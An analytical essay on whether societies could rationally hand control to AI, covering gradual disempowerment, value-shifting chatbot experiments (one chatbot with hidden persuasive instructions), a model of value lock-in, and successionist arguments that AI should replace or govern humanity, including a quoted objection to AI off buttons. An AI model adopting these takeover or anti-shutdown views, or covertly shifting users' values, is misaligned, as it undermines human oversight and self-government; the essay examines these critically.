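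This wider impartiality creates a difficulty for the altruist. She biases the result if she counts only the preferences of people who share her commitment to doing good, but if she sets all her own values aside, she has no standard for deciding whose preferences deserve weight. Counting more people may not help the islanders either. They would have to include both the grandchildren who would be glad the family had moved and those who would be glad it had stayed. If the two groups were equally large and felt equally strongly, their preferences would cancel out, leaving the islanders with only their own views.

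### When predecessors and successors disagree

If we ignore disagreement within each generation, there are four possible combinations of verdicts on a change.

| | Successors approve | Successors reject |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessors approve | Nobody objects, though both may be mistaken | Those living with the change object to it |
| Predecessors reject | Those living with the change welcome it over earlier objections | Nobody defends the change |

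A change that both predecessors and successors reject has little in its favor, since the successors condemn it even though it formed them. A change that both approve of has a good claim to be an improvement, but Pettigrew's example of the eager adopter shows that people can prefer an option both before and after taking it and still miss a better one. If the predecessors approve of a change and the successors reject it, the successors seem to have the stronger case, because they know how it turned out and object to it despite having grown up with it. If the islanders' grandchildren hated the mainland, the fact that the move had looked good from the island would not answer their objection.

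The hardest case is a change that the predecessors reject and the successors approve of. An outside power might impose it, or it might come about without anyone choosing it. Familiar examples support opposite conclusions. A conquered people may fight to keep its language and religion, while its great-grandchildren are loyal to the empire and pity their ancestors. Few of us think their loyalty justifies the conquest. Slaveholders resisted abolition, but hardly any of their descendants would undo it, and in this case most people side with the successors.

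The best argument for the predecessors' authority is that the change did not produce their values. In Paul's retelling of the Ulysses story in *The Paradox of Empathy*, people who have heard the Sirens' song say it has given their lives deep meaning, while those who haven't think it has corrupted the hearers. The hearers' testimony is not independent of the change, so Ulysses has a reason to discount it, and the islanders could discount their grandchildren's future praise of the mainland for the same reason. But life on the island formed the islanders' values just as the mainland will form their grandchildren's, so the islanders' attachment to island life may be as predictable as their grandchildren's attachment to life on the mainland.

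The successors can reply that they have lived under the new arrangement and that the lives in question are their own. The encyclopedia discusses people with dementia who once left instructions about their care and now want something else. If dementia has transformed someone, binding him to his old instructions is like binding him to another person's wishes. Likewise, the islanders' objections shouldn't dictate how their great-grandchildren live. But this argument supports the great-grandchildren's authority only over their own lives. They can't settle whether the islanders should have moved, because they know only one of the two arrangements and the islanders had lives at stake too.

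Perhaps, then, neither side has authority, because each arrangement forms the people who prefer it. In Paul's version of the story, no neutral observer can determine whether the song is harmful. This seems right when the two sides differ only about which way of life is better, but they will usually share some values. If both want their children to survive infancy, either side can compare infant death rates under the two arrangements without deferring to the other.

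In the case of abolition, the predecessors included enslaved people, many of whom wanted it. People who approve of abolition today therefore agree with people whose values it had not formed. The loyalty of the empire's subjects is much weaker evidence that the conquest was good, unless there was similar support for it beforehand. Asking what most predecessors thought can hide this difference, especially if the old arrangement silenced the people it treated worst.

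The predecessors have to choose whether or not they have authority over the final verdict, but they may be able to leave their successors free to reverse the decision. If the islanders' grandchildren could return to the island but chose to stay on the mainland, their approval of the move would at least reflect their own choice. They might also approve if the move had made returning impossible, but they would have had no way to refuse it.

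## Whether a handover to AI would be a decision or a drift

The islanders held a vote, but a society could hand control to AI without one. Whether its people had decided anything would then depend on what they believed at the time. Ullmann-Margalit used such beliefs to distinguish between opting, converting and drifting. Although she devised these distinctions to describe people's private lives, they can also help classify a handover.

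### Three routes to a handover

Suppose first that most governments sign a treaty giving a group of AI systems authority over budgets, laws and armed forces, and that each country ratifies it by referendum. The campaign lasts two years, and everyone understands that no later vote could take the power back. This case comes closest to opting. The voters make the change themselves, believe they could refuse, and know they can't undo it. People would also go on comparing AI rule with the self-government they gave up. But the choice might not transform the voters at their core, as opting requires. A retired voter might keep her old values for the rest of her life, and the deep change might come only in people who grow up under the treaty.

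In a second case, a movement spreads the belief that AI rule is humanity's destiny. Its members see human government as a long history of war and cruelty, and they help AI systems into power because they can imagine no other future. They expect a profound and permanent change but don't think they are choosing it, so they are converts. The handover happens to people outside the movement, like conscription, so they are neither opting nor converting.

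People can make a false prediction come true by acting on it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, a sociological critique of gradual accounts of AI risk, recalls Robert Merton's idea of the self-fulfilling prophecy. If customers wrongly believe that their bank is failing, they withdraw their money and it fails. If enough people thought AI rule was inevitable, they might likewise stop training human officials and organising opposition, until nobody could prevent it. Ullmann-Margalit suspected that people sometimes make one option look inevitable to escape the strain of opting, so people who say AI rule is coming anyway may be disguising a decision.

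In the third case, nobody proposes a handover. Over forty years, a tax office lets software assess returns, hospitals let it set their budgets, courts let it decide routine cases, and ministers come to sign whatever their systems recommend. The people involved know they are making decisions, but none of them sees a turning point. Ullmann-Margalit calls this drifting. One of her examples is drug addiction, which resembles delegation if each step makes people want the next one more.

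| Mark of opting | Treaty or vote | Movement | Convenient delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The choosers' core values change sharply | Perhaps, though later generations may change more | Yes, among members | No, any change is gradual |
| The change is irrevocable | Yes | Yes, if the movement succeeds | Only after many steps |
| People believe they have a genuine choice | Yes | No | Yes, about each step |
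| People believe the step is core-affecting and irrevocable | Yes | Yes | No |
| The rejected option stays in view | Yes | Yes, as something to condemn | Hardly, since nobody rejected it |
| Closest type | Opting | Converting | Drifting |

A handover might combine drift and decision. A government might delegate to AI systems for forty years, until it could no longer collect taxes or run hospitals without them, and then hold a referendum on making the arrangement permanent. The vote would look like opting, but the voters would have no viable alternative.

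### When the choice is official and collective

Ullmann-Margalit set aside official decisions, in which different people can meet different criteria for opting. The minister who signs the treaty may understand that it is final but never change his own values. The children who grow up under it have no part in the decision, yet their values change most.

Voters may also hold different beliefs about the same decision. Suppose 100 people all vote for the treaty. Forty think they have a real choice but expect to be able to reverse it, so by Ullmann-Margalit's definitions they are drifting. Another forty know the treaty is permanent but think it would happen whatever they did, so they are converting. The remaining twenty think they have a real choice and know it is permanent. Opting requires both beliefs, and although sixty people hold each one, only these twenty hold both. A government could truthfully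 say that most voters knew they could refuse and that most knew the treaty was permanent, even though four in five had not made the choice with both facts in mind.

A collective choice can also be irreversible in practice while remaining reversible in law. A parliament might keep the legal right to repeal the treaty long after the country had lost the engineers and administrators it would need to govern itself. If the treaty gave AI systems command of the police, repeal might also depend on those systems' cooperation.

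Unlike a person, a society may be able to observe the option it rejected, because people can see how human government is faring in any countries that refuse the treaty. Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds in different places, because the European Union regulates it more strictly than the United States, and the Communist Party controls its deployment in China. These differences would provide useful evidence, but a government that fears falling behind its neighbours may conclude that it has no alternative. Its decision then resembles a conversion, even if it calls a vote.

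Ullmann-Margalit thought a person who treats a fateful first step as an ordinary one may be deceiving herself. The final difference is that an official who knows a step is fateful can deceive other people about it. He has a motive to do so, because he needs less consent for a software contract than for a constitutional change.

### How delegation could lead to disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how the third route could end in a permanent loss of human influence without any AI system seizing power. The argument has six steps:

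1. Economies, states and cultures currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems responsive deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems depend on human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards behaviour that harms people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do.
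5. A loss of influence in one system spreads to others, as when companies use their wealth to change laws and public opinion.
6. If the systems drift far enough together, humans can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may be unable to secure even basic necessities.

The second step is easiest to see in the economy. In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at around 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. A person can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work to supply it, and she has the money mainly because an employer pays for her work. If AI could do her job more cheaply, she would lose her income, and firms would lose their reason to produce what she wants, unless the government gave her money.

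Competition drives the handover. A company that has people check every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. Workers who expect AI to take over an occupation stop training for it, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire and more reason to automate.

States have depended on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and everyday compliance, so rulers have had a reason to educate people and grant them rights. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would need its citizens less. Ideas that badly harmed their followers have tended to disappear when the communities that held them failed. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology could survive after those communities failed.

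*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks, and growing prosperity may hide the loss. The paper compares this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now have better tools and wider audiences although their cultures are marginal within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet their basic needs while the economy appears wealthy.

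Competition also makes "drifting" a less accurate name for what the participants are doing. Suppose a company director would rather keep her human managers but would go bankrupt if she did. She does not believe that she has a viable alternative to replacing them with software, or that buying the software is a turning point in history. Ullmann-Margalit had no name for people who lack both beliefs. Better information would also help the director less than it would help an ordinary drifter. A man who realises he is drifting into a marriage can break off the engagement. But even if every director in an industry understood where automation was leading, each might still have to continue, because stopping alone would ruin her own firm without stopping the others.

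### Whether people would resist

Jedlička objects that such accounts treat society as passive. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, one loss of influence leads to another, but little counteracts these losses. Jedlička argues that people interpret what is happening to them, form organisations and fight back. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, unions in creative industries have gone on strike over the use of AI. Jedlička expects that as AI spreads, a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose livelihoods depend on it may face organised resistance. Differences between countries also make a single "global and permanent" outcome less likely. Jedlička suggests that the greatest upheaval could come before any very powerful AI exists, because people expect it to arrive.

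*Gradual Disempowerment* does consider whether people would notice and coordinate. It argues that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. This explains why resistance would be difficult but doesn't show that it would fail, so Jedlička's objection is a good reason to doubt that the process would run smoothly.

The objection is weaker for the later stages. A writers' strike puts pressure on studios because they need scripts. Employers could do without the Luddites, and Jedlička concedes that such revolts often had only short-lived effects. If AI removed the need for most human labour, strikers would have little to withhold. Resistance would then have its best chance early, when the harm was least obvious. Jedlička uses the historical cases to help readers think about AI and doesn't estimate how often resistance would succeed.

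Open conflict would also change how we should classify the handover. An election fought over AI would make people who had been drifting aware that they had reached a turning point. If they then voted to continue, they would be much closer to opting, whatever they had believed during the previous twenty years.

### Approving every step and rejecting the end

Delegation could also proceed without resistance if it changed what people objected to. *Gradual Disempowerment* acknowledges that culture shapes people's preferences as well as reflecting them. This is a problem for the paper's own definition of alignment, which is the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want. If people came to want their own disempowerment, a system that disempowered them would count as aligned. The paper replies that one can still examine how a culture affects human welfare, but that means using a standard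 other than preference.

A simple example shows how changing preferences could lead a society to a complete handover. Suppose the society can give AI control of five areas of government in turn: tax assessment, public budgets, the courts, the drafting of laws and command of the armed forces. At each stage, people have grown used to the current arrangement and would like AI to run exactly one more area. We can measure how much they dislike an arrangement by how many areas it differs from their ideal.

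| Areas handed over so far | Ideal number | Dislike of stopping here | Dislike of adding one | Dislike of handing over all five | Dislike of returning to none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | – | 0 | 5 |

The society votes five times and unanimously approves each step. But at the start, everyone would have voted against handing over all five areas at once, because they disliked that outcome four times as much as leaving things alone. After two steps, people prefer a complete handover to the original arrangement. By the end, they consider the original arrangement the worst possible.

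Nobody in this example lies, forces anyone or gets the facts wrong. The example also doesn't require putting different values on one scale, because each vote compares options by the values people hold at the time. Decision theory requires a person with stable preferences who prefers B to A and C to B to prefer C to A, but this rule doesn't apply when people prefer B to A by one set of values and C to B by another. Everyone can therefore consent to every step without consenting to the whole sequence by the values they started with.

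The first voters might foresee this. Suppose that handing over tax assessment leads to a complete handover with probability q, and that otherwise the process stops after that one step. If we treat the numbers in the first row as losses of utility, taking the step has an expected loss of 4 × q + 0 × (1 − q) = 4q, while refusing it has a loss of 1. By their present values, the voters should take the step only if q is below 1/4. If q is higher, they should refuse to hand over tax assessment, even though they want to, because of what it might lead them to want later.

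But the same pattern occurs in changes that most people now welcome. Britain extended the vote in stages between 1832 and 1928, and many supporters of the first reform would have been appalled by the last. If the people who begin a series of changes could always veto where it ends, they would have blocked this one too. The example shows that consent to each step can't justify the result, though the result may still be good.

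There are two reasons to trust consent to extending the vote more than consent to delegating to AI. Many of the people who gained the vote had wanted it before any reform could have changed their values, and the larger electorate kept the power to change the law again. A society delegating to AI might have neither safeguard, especially once it had handed over control of its armed forces. Its consent to the third or fourth step of delegation would be worth more if a refusal would still take effect.

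### Experiments on AI and people's values

The example assumes that people's ideals move ahead each time their practice does. Nobody has tested this for government by AI, but two experiments from 2026 measured whether talking to an AI system changes people's moral judgments or priorities.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, April 2026) reports a study of 53 young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong. In each of eight rounds, participants rated how immoral an act was from 1 to 9, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and rated the act again. In one of the acts, a manager promoted a relative who had performed poorly. In four rounds, the chatbot discussed the act, with hidden instructions to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. In the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects, such as cats and dogs.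 Forty-seven participants rated the acts again 14 to 16 days later.

| What the chatbot did | Average rating before | Just after | After 14–16 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Discussed something neutral (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Both shifts were large by psychologists' usual standard, a Cohen's d of 0.8, which means a change of 0.8 standard deviations. The shift towards strictness had a d of about 1.6 immediately and above 2 at the follow-up, and the shift towards leniency had a d of 0.83 to 1.05. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that they hadn't noticed its influence.

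The immediate effect is better established than the lasting one. When people give an extreme rating and are asked again later, their second answer tends to be closer to the middle, even without persuasion. This chatbot always pushed towards the middle, so its effect would look the same as that tendency. In the neutral rounds, ratings that started above 5 held steady during the session but fell over the following two weeks. Teng and colleagues point out that the persuaded ratings did not move significantly over those weeks, but the neutral ratings may have been making the same shift later. The study also had no rounds in which people thought about the act for five minutes without a chatbot arguing for either side, and reflection alone might have made their ratings less extreme.

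The participants' views on punishment changed much less. After the chatbot argued for leniency, they didn't significantly lower the punishment they thought people deserved. After the chatbot argued for strictness, they raised that punishment significantly only at the follow-up. People can change their opinion of a particular manager without changing what they think society should do.

The September study, *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured broader values and involved no attempt to persuade participants. Its researchers registered their plan in advance and randomly assigned 200 American adults to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or a fixed text written by AI, 50 to each. Participants advised strangers on three dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when one's partner wants to stay. They filled in a questionnaire about their own values after each dilemma. Those assigned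 a chatbot used it only for the second dilemma, in a conversation of up to ten minutes.

After the conversation, participants gave more weight to personal goals relative to social ones. On a six-point scale, the shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points larger than in the control group, which read the fixed text, a standardised effect of 0.37 to 0.51. Most of the shift came from higher ratings of self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power, while raw ratings of concern for others barely changed. By the third dilemma, later in a session that half the participants finished in under 29 minutes, the difference between the groups had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08. The conversations took a few minutes longer than reading the text, so the extra time spent thinking may explain part of the shift.

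Neither experiment comes close to showing a lasting change across a society. Such a change would require many people to move in the same direction, stay there for years and pass the new values on. In the Hong Kong experiment, the change may have lasted two weeks, but the chatbot pushed strict people towards leniency and lenient people towards strictness. Across a whole population, that could reduce disagreement without changing the average. In the American study, users of three different companies' systems all moved in the same direction, but the change disappeared almost at once.

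Repeated use might produce a different result. Suppose each conversation shifts someone by 0.4 points on the six-point scale, and 5 per cent of that shift, or 0.02 points, remains. A study with 50 people in each group could not have detected an effect that small, but if the effects added up, fifty conversations would move that person a full point. People might instead become used to the influence and stop responding to it. Neither experiment followed anyone through months of ordinary use.

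### A model in which assistants hold people back

Researchers at Google DeepMind reached a different worry by mathematics. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, published in July 2026, they modelled a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant that learns its user's values. The model represents values as points in a space. V stands for the user's present values, M for the assistant's picture of them, and E for the values that would best fit current conditions. At each step, the assistant updates its picture:

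M(t+1) = (1 − λ) × M(t) + λ × V(t)

The assistant keeps most of its old picture and mixes in a fraction λ of what the user values now, so M is a running average of the user's past. The user's values then change as follows:

V(t+1) = V(t) + random exploration + influence of friends + α × (M(t) − V(t)) + w × (E(t) − V(t))

The α term is the assistant's influence, which pulls the user towards the assistant's picture of her, and therefore towards her past values. The w term is what she learns from the world, which pulls her towards values that suit present conditions.

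The paper's default settings are α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05. Suppose conditions change by one small unit at every step, and ignore friends and random exploration. Once the system settles, the user also changes by one unit per step. The assistant trails her by 1/λ = 10 units, so it pulls her back by 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit per step. To keep up her pace despite this pull, she must learn 2 units per step from the world, which happens when she lags behind conditions by 2/0.05 = 40 units. Without the pull, she would need to learn only 1 unit per step and would lag by 20. In general, if conditions change at speed v, the lag is v × (α + λ)/(λ × w).

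Her values still change, but they stay further out of date. With a stronger pull and a slower assistant, users stay close to their old values for a long time after a sudden upheaval, which the paper calls value lock-in. The model assumes that people trust an assistant that agrees with them, even when both are out of touch, so they may not notice. If institutions follow what people value, the whole society changes more slowly. When institutions respond as quickly as individuals learn, change proceeds at half its outside speed without the assistants' pull, at a third with the default settings, and at a sixth if the pull is four times as strong.

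The DeepMind researchers' model assumes that an assistant draws its user towards her own past. In the model, assistants slow changes in people's values, and after an upheaval they can almost freeze those values if the pull is strong and the assistant learns slowly. Conversations with AI moved people's values in the experiments, but this is compatible with the model because the chatbots had a different kind of influence. The chatbot in Hong Kong had instructions to draw people somewhere other than their own past, and the chatbots in the American study had no instructions to preserve anyone's priorities.

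*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* also includes a version closer to the Hong Kong experiment. If developers give every assistant the same fixed set of values, C, the assistant's picture becomes a mixture of C and the user's values, and this steadily pulls all users towards C. Suppose C is 0 and two communities have no contact, with conditions favouring a value of +1 in one and −1 in the other. If the pull towards C is as strong as the influence of what people learn from the world, the communities settle at +0.5 and −0.5.

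In the society that hands over five areas of government, if assistants held people to their starting ideal, voters would hand over tax assessment but then refuse to hand over public budgets, so the chain of approvals would break at the second vote. If developers instead built in values that favoured delegation, assistants could help to produce each new majority.

The model is not supported by data from real users, and the paper acknowledges two relevant limits. The population never changes, so the model leaves out people born after AI assistants arrive, who would have no earlier values for an assistant to hold them to. The model also defines the right values as whichever ones fit current conditions. If a society were abandoning its protection of human rights, a user whose assistant kept her attached to them would count as badly adapted, even though holding on to old values might be the best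 defence against a harmful drift.

### Consent after technology has changed its users

Before the present generation of chatbots existed, Paul asked whose values should count in such cases. She discussed social media with the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin in *Do You Want To Become A Vampire?* (2021), a Center for Humane Technology podcast episode. A person deciding whether to join a platform can go by her present preferences or by those she will have as a user, just as someone offered a vampire's bite can go by human or vampire preferences. The episode's summary gives parenthood, war and becoming a TikTok influencer as examples of transformative experiences.

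The discussion casts doubt on the usual idea of informed consent. A company can tell a new user what data it collects and how much time people spend on its service. But if the service will change what she wants, this information may give her little basis for deciding whether to join. Her continued use doesn't prove informed consent either, since the service may have produced the preferences that keep her there. The evidence on chatbots doesn't support a claim this strong, but the argument explains why even temporary or partial changes in values matter to consent.

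The Center for Humane Technology mentions two possible ways out. One is to choose whatever allows the game to continue, an idea from James Carse's book on finite and infinite games. The other is to prefer choices that take more people's interests into account. The first counts against any step that would prevent later ones, such as giving up command of the armed forces, but it is little help in choosing among reversible steps. The second helps when a company ignores people its product harms, but it provides no way to weigh a user's interests as she sees them before joining against her interests as she sees them afterwards.

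Gradual delegation makes it harder to identify the people whose unchanged preferences might count. Someone who has never used a social network can say what she thinks of it before she joins. But if a country votes to let AI set its taxes, then its public budgets, and later votes on AI judges, everyone in that third vote has already lived with the results of the first two for years. That experience may already have influenced what they want from a court.

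## Arguments for and against a deliberate handover

A society that chose a handover openly, in one decision, could at least consult its people before AI rule had influenced their answers. Some writers and technologists hope people would agree to the handover, mostly for reasons that have little to do with how anyone would feel afterwards.

### What supporters of a handover argue

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by Sigal Samuel, describes an invitation-only symposium held in New York in September 2025 on the "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to replace humanity. The organiser, an AI market researcher named Dan Faggella, compared humanity to a torch carrying the flame of consciousness. If AI could spread the flame much further, and create forms of bliss and moral value that people can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it?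 Faggella also hosts an interview series about which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity", as he puts it in *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*.

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, calls AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" in *The future of AI* (2026) and says we should embrace it with courage and pride. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he also thinks it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reposts part of a Wall Street Journal essay in which he compares AIs to children and asks whether a parent would want a button for turning off a child who did the wrong thing. When the interviewer asked about AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton said he didn't think there was "anything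 sacred about human DNA".

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligent machines to children. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted that the machines would inherit human culture and displace biological humans. In *Robot* (1999), he argued that we should give these descendants every advantage and bow out when we could no longer contribute.

The comparison with children is a weaker argument for handing over control than Sutton and Moravec suggest. If AI systems have interests of their own, we may owe them consideration, as parents owe it to their children. But parents don't owe their children power over everyone else, and societies use courts and police to restrain their citizens even though they have no off button for them. Even if a handover is inevitable, that isn't a reason to approve of it, since people can recognise that death is inevitable without welcoming it.

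Other supporters want humans to live on under AI rule. The critical essay *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who writes that if we had built a godlike AI and satisfied ourselves that it was fully aligned, he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Mills (2026) reported a related view inside Anthropic in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. On this view, once AI has proved better than people at curing diseases and preventing disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, for humans to keep control. Supporters compare this with self-driving cars, which people should arguably use once statistics show that they are safer than human drivers.

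Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied holding such a view. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports his view that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He also distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. That distinction weakens the argument from cars. A regulator can compare deaths per million miles because everyone wants fewer deaths on the road, but governing includes deciding what to aim for, which has no agreed measure.

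### Better successors and approving successors

All these supporters argue that AI would be better because it would be wiser, more capable or richer in valuable experience. None of their arguments depends on the successors' approval. Faggella and Alexander both appeal to the judgement of the predecessors. Faggella's test of a worthy successor is whether we would want it to take over, and Alexander would hand over power only after people had satisfied themselves about the AI.

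Whether AI successors would be better than humans is a separate question from whether they would approve of the handover. A civilisation of happy and generous AI systems might think that displacing humans had been a terrible wrong. Another might produce endless speeches in praise of the handover while containing no conscious experience at all.

Someone could nevertheless argue from the successors' approval:

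1. Those who live after the handover will endorse it.
2. Present values have no special authority over theirs.
3. So present objections should not decide whether the handover goes ahead.

The second premise is plausible, since history formed our values just as AI rule would form our descendants' values. But people would probably endorse whichever choice they grew up under, whether handover or refusal, so their approval would support both options equally. Discounting today's objections wouldn't be a reason for the handover either. And some of those objections don't depend on whose values are better. A woman who has to live under a government she voted against, and can never vote out, can object that she didn't consent to it, even if her grandchildren admire it.

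### Approval that developers can train in

Parents and schools influence children's values, but children often rebel. The developers of an AI system can reward it in training for praising a handover, and discard versions that criticise one. Suppose that after such training, 99 per cent of systems would approve of a good handover and 95 per cent would approve of a bad one. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Someone who thought a handover was as likely to be good as bad should raise her estimate that it is good from 50 to about 51 per cent after hearing that a system approved.

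Consulting more systems might not help. A hundred independent judges with that likelihood ratio would multiply the odds by about 62. But copies of one model have had the same training, so whatever made one approve probably made them all approve. Counting their approvals as independent evidence would be like buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its report is true, an example from Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*.

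Objections would be much more informative. In this example, a system objects to 5 per cent of bad handovers and 1 per cent of good ones, so one objection makes the odds that the handover was bad five times higher. A society that wanted to learn from its AI successors should therefore protect the ones that dissent, though after a full handover it would rely on the other AI systems to protect them.

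An AI system's approval can also count as some evidence for a handover if developers trained the system for another purpose. If they trained it only to report honestly on health and education, and it then approved of a handover because fewer children were dying, its approval would reflect a fact that people could check. People could also assess the system's arguments before deciding. They can check a mathematical proof from an AI system step by step without trusting the system, but they have no comparable test for an argument about how to live. There is also some evidence that conversations with AI can shift people's moral judgements, so finding the system's argument convincing isn't a reliable check.

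The same discount applies when AI systems favour human control. Mills reports that, according to an Anthropic spokesperson, the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. This training may be a sensible precaution, but it makes Claude's support for human oversight weak evidence that humans ought to stay in charge.

Working on AI may have a similar effect on people. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that people who build AI while fearing its consequences feel a painful conflict, which helps spread stories that cast them as heroes, such as successionism. If that explanation is right, AI researchers' enthusiasm is weaker evidence for succession than their expertise might suggest. But it doesn't show that their arguments are wrong, and one could just as easily explain most people's loyalty to humanity by the fact that they are human.

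### The first and only case

An opponent of the handover might adapt Paul's argument about parenthood and say that nobody can rationally choose a handover because nobody can know what life after it would be worth.

Paul's critics replied that prospective parents can learn a good deal from people who already have children. Nobody can learn about a handover this way, because nobody has lived after one. A worldwide handover would also happen only once, so by the time people could describe life after it, nobody would still have the choice to make. If a single country went first, the others could watch, but they would learn mainly about AI rule in a world where human governments still existed.

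A deliberate handover has some partial precedents. Castro reports that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy. Many people in history could not remove their rulers, and their experience gives good reason to fear unaccountable power. But those rulers were human, with human ambitions and lifespans. Companies and cities that delegate work to AI provide evidence about AI, but only about systems that people can still correct or switch off. A system might behave differently once nobody could correct it, and no trial can reproduce that condition without giving up control.

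This ignorance also weakens the case against a handover. If nobody can estimate the value of life after a handover, nobody can be confident that it would be worse than life under human control. Paul accepts the same consequence for parenthood. An opponent who describes AI rule as a gilded cage relies on imagination as much as Faggella does when he speaks of undreamt-of bliss.

Refusing for now is easier to defend than refusing forever. Let continued human control be worth 0, and suppose that a handover is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10. Its expected utility is 0, so choosing today is a toss-up. Now suppose that people can wait at a cost of *c*, with a probability *r* of discovering which kind of handover it would be. They would accept a good one and refuse a bad one, so waiting is worth

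r × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) − c = 5r − c

If *c* is 1, waiting is worth 1.5 when *r* is 0.5, but −0.5 when *r* is only 0.1. Ignorance is therefore a reason to wait only if people can expect to learn enough to justify the delay. *r* stays low because there is no realistic way to run a trial. Supporters of a handover would add that *c* is high, because people will die of diseases that a better government might have cured. But AI systems can help to find cures without running the government, so a handover isn't needed for much of that benefit.

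The calculation scores both options by one set of values and leaves out duties. Someone who thinks no generation has the right to give away its descendants' self-government would oppose a handover however pleasant those descendants' lives would be.

### Human control would change values too

People who reject a handover often fear that their values would disappear, but those values may not last under human control either. Samuel points out that "human" has never been a fixed category, since farming changed our jaws and algorithms are now changing our attention. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that much of the fear of AI is really fear of the future, because our descendants' values would drift far from ours even without AI.

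Even without a handover, the future might not contain humans like us. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, warns that the label hides the fact that many technologists who reject successionism still want posthumans to take over from our biological species. These posthumans would be transformed versions of people, perhaps with minds uploaded to computers. A vote to keep humans in control could also lead to this outcome, so the choice may be between two transformations.

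Our values could change under either human government or AI rule, but one might preserve more of them than the other. For example, seven of our ten deepest commitments might survive three centuries of human government, while only two would survive the same period of AI rule. Alternatively, a powerful AI ordered to enforce the values of 2026 might preserve them much better than our great-grandchildren would. Few opponents of a handover would find this attractive, since many of them seem to care more about leaving people able to revise their own values than about keeping any particular set.

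Opponents of a handover may also be attached to human government just because it is familiar. In 2006, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a "reversal test" for this kind of status quo bias. The test is to ask people who oppose changing something in one direction whether they would also oppose changing it in the other and, if so, why the present level should happen to be the best. One could ask opponents of a handover to imagine that kindly AI systems had governed for centuries and that a party now proposed to put humans in charge. Those who would vote for the change have a reason that doesn't depend on habit, while the rest may simply prefer whatever is established.

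Keeping control is still more reversible than handing it over, because a society that keeps control can hand it over later, while people living under a lasting handover can't undo it. But the difference is smaller than it first appears, since human governments also do things that can't be undone. They have let languages and species die out, and a nuclear war could destroy a society before it decides. A society can also lose control by gradually delegating it while believing that it has postponed the decision.

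A handover might include a promise to return power whenever humans asked for it. If people could reliably enforce that promise, they would still have ultimate control, so the handover wouldn't be complete. Otherwise, they would depend on the AI systems' goodwill. Even a dependable promise would protect only people who still wanted an alternative to AI rule, and living under that rule might stop them from wanting one.

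### Whether one side's values are correct

Realists about value think that some things are good or bad whatever anyone believes about them. For a realist, the question is whether predecessors or successors, if either, have the correct values, rather than which of them has more authority. A handover that horrifies us might still be an improvement if our successors' values are correct. If ours are correct, the result might be a disaster that nobody notices because our successors are content with it.

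Faggella's picture of the flame fits this way of thinking, since he treats value as something the universe could have more or less of. Samuel objects that there is no value from a cosmic vantage point because "it's always value to someone", and humans are valuable to themselves. On this view, the mere possibility of a more valuable species isn't enough reason for us to step aside. But if AI successors were conscious, they would be someone too, and their lives could have value to them. A realist also doesn't have to agree with Faggella, because the correct values might include a special concern for human life or for self-government.

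Realism gives the dispute an answer without giving either side a way to find it. Suppose that predecessors judge such questions correctly with probability *a* and successors with probability *b*, that their errors are independent, and that we have no other evidence. If predecessors call the handover bad and successors call it good, the probability that the successors are right is

b(1 − a) / [b(1 − a) + a(1 − b)]

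If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.9, this comes to 0.36/0.42, or about 0.86, and we should defer to the successors. If *b* is only 0.5, it comes to 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, and we should trust ourselves. To estimate *b*, someone would need to compare the successors' judgements with a list of correct answers, but predecessors and successors would each write that list from their own values.

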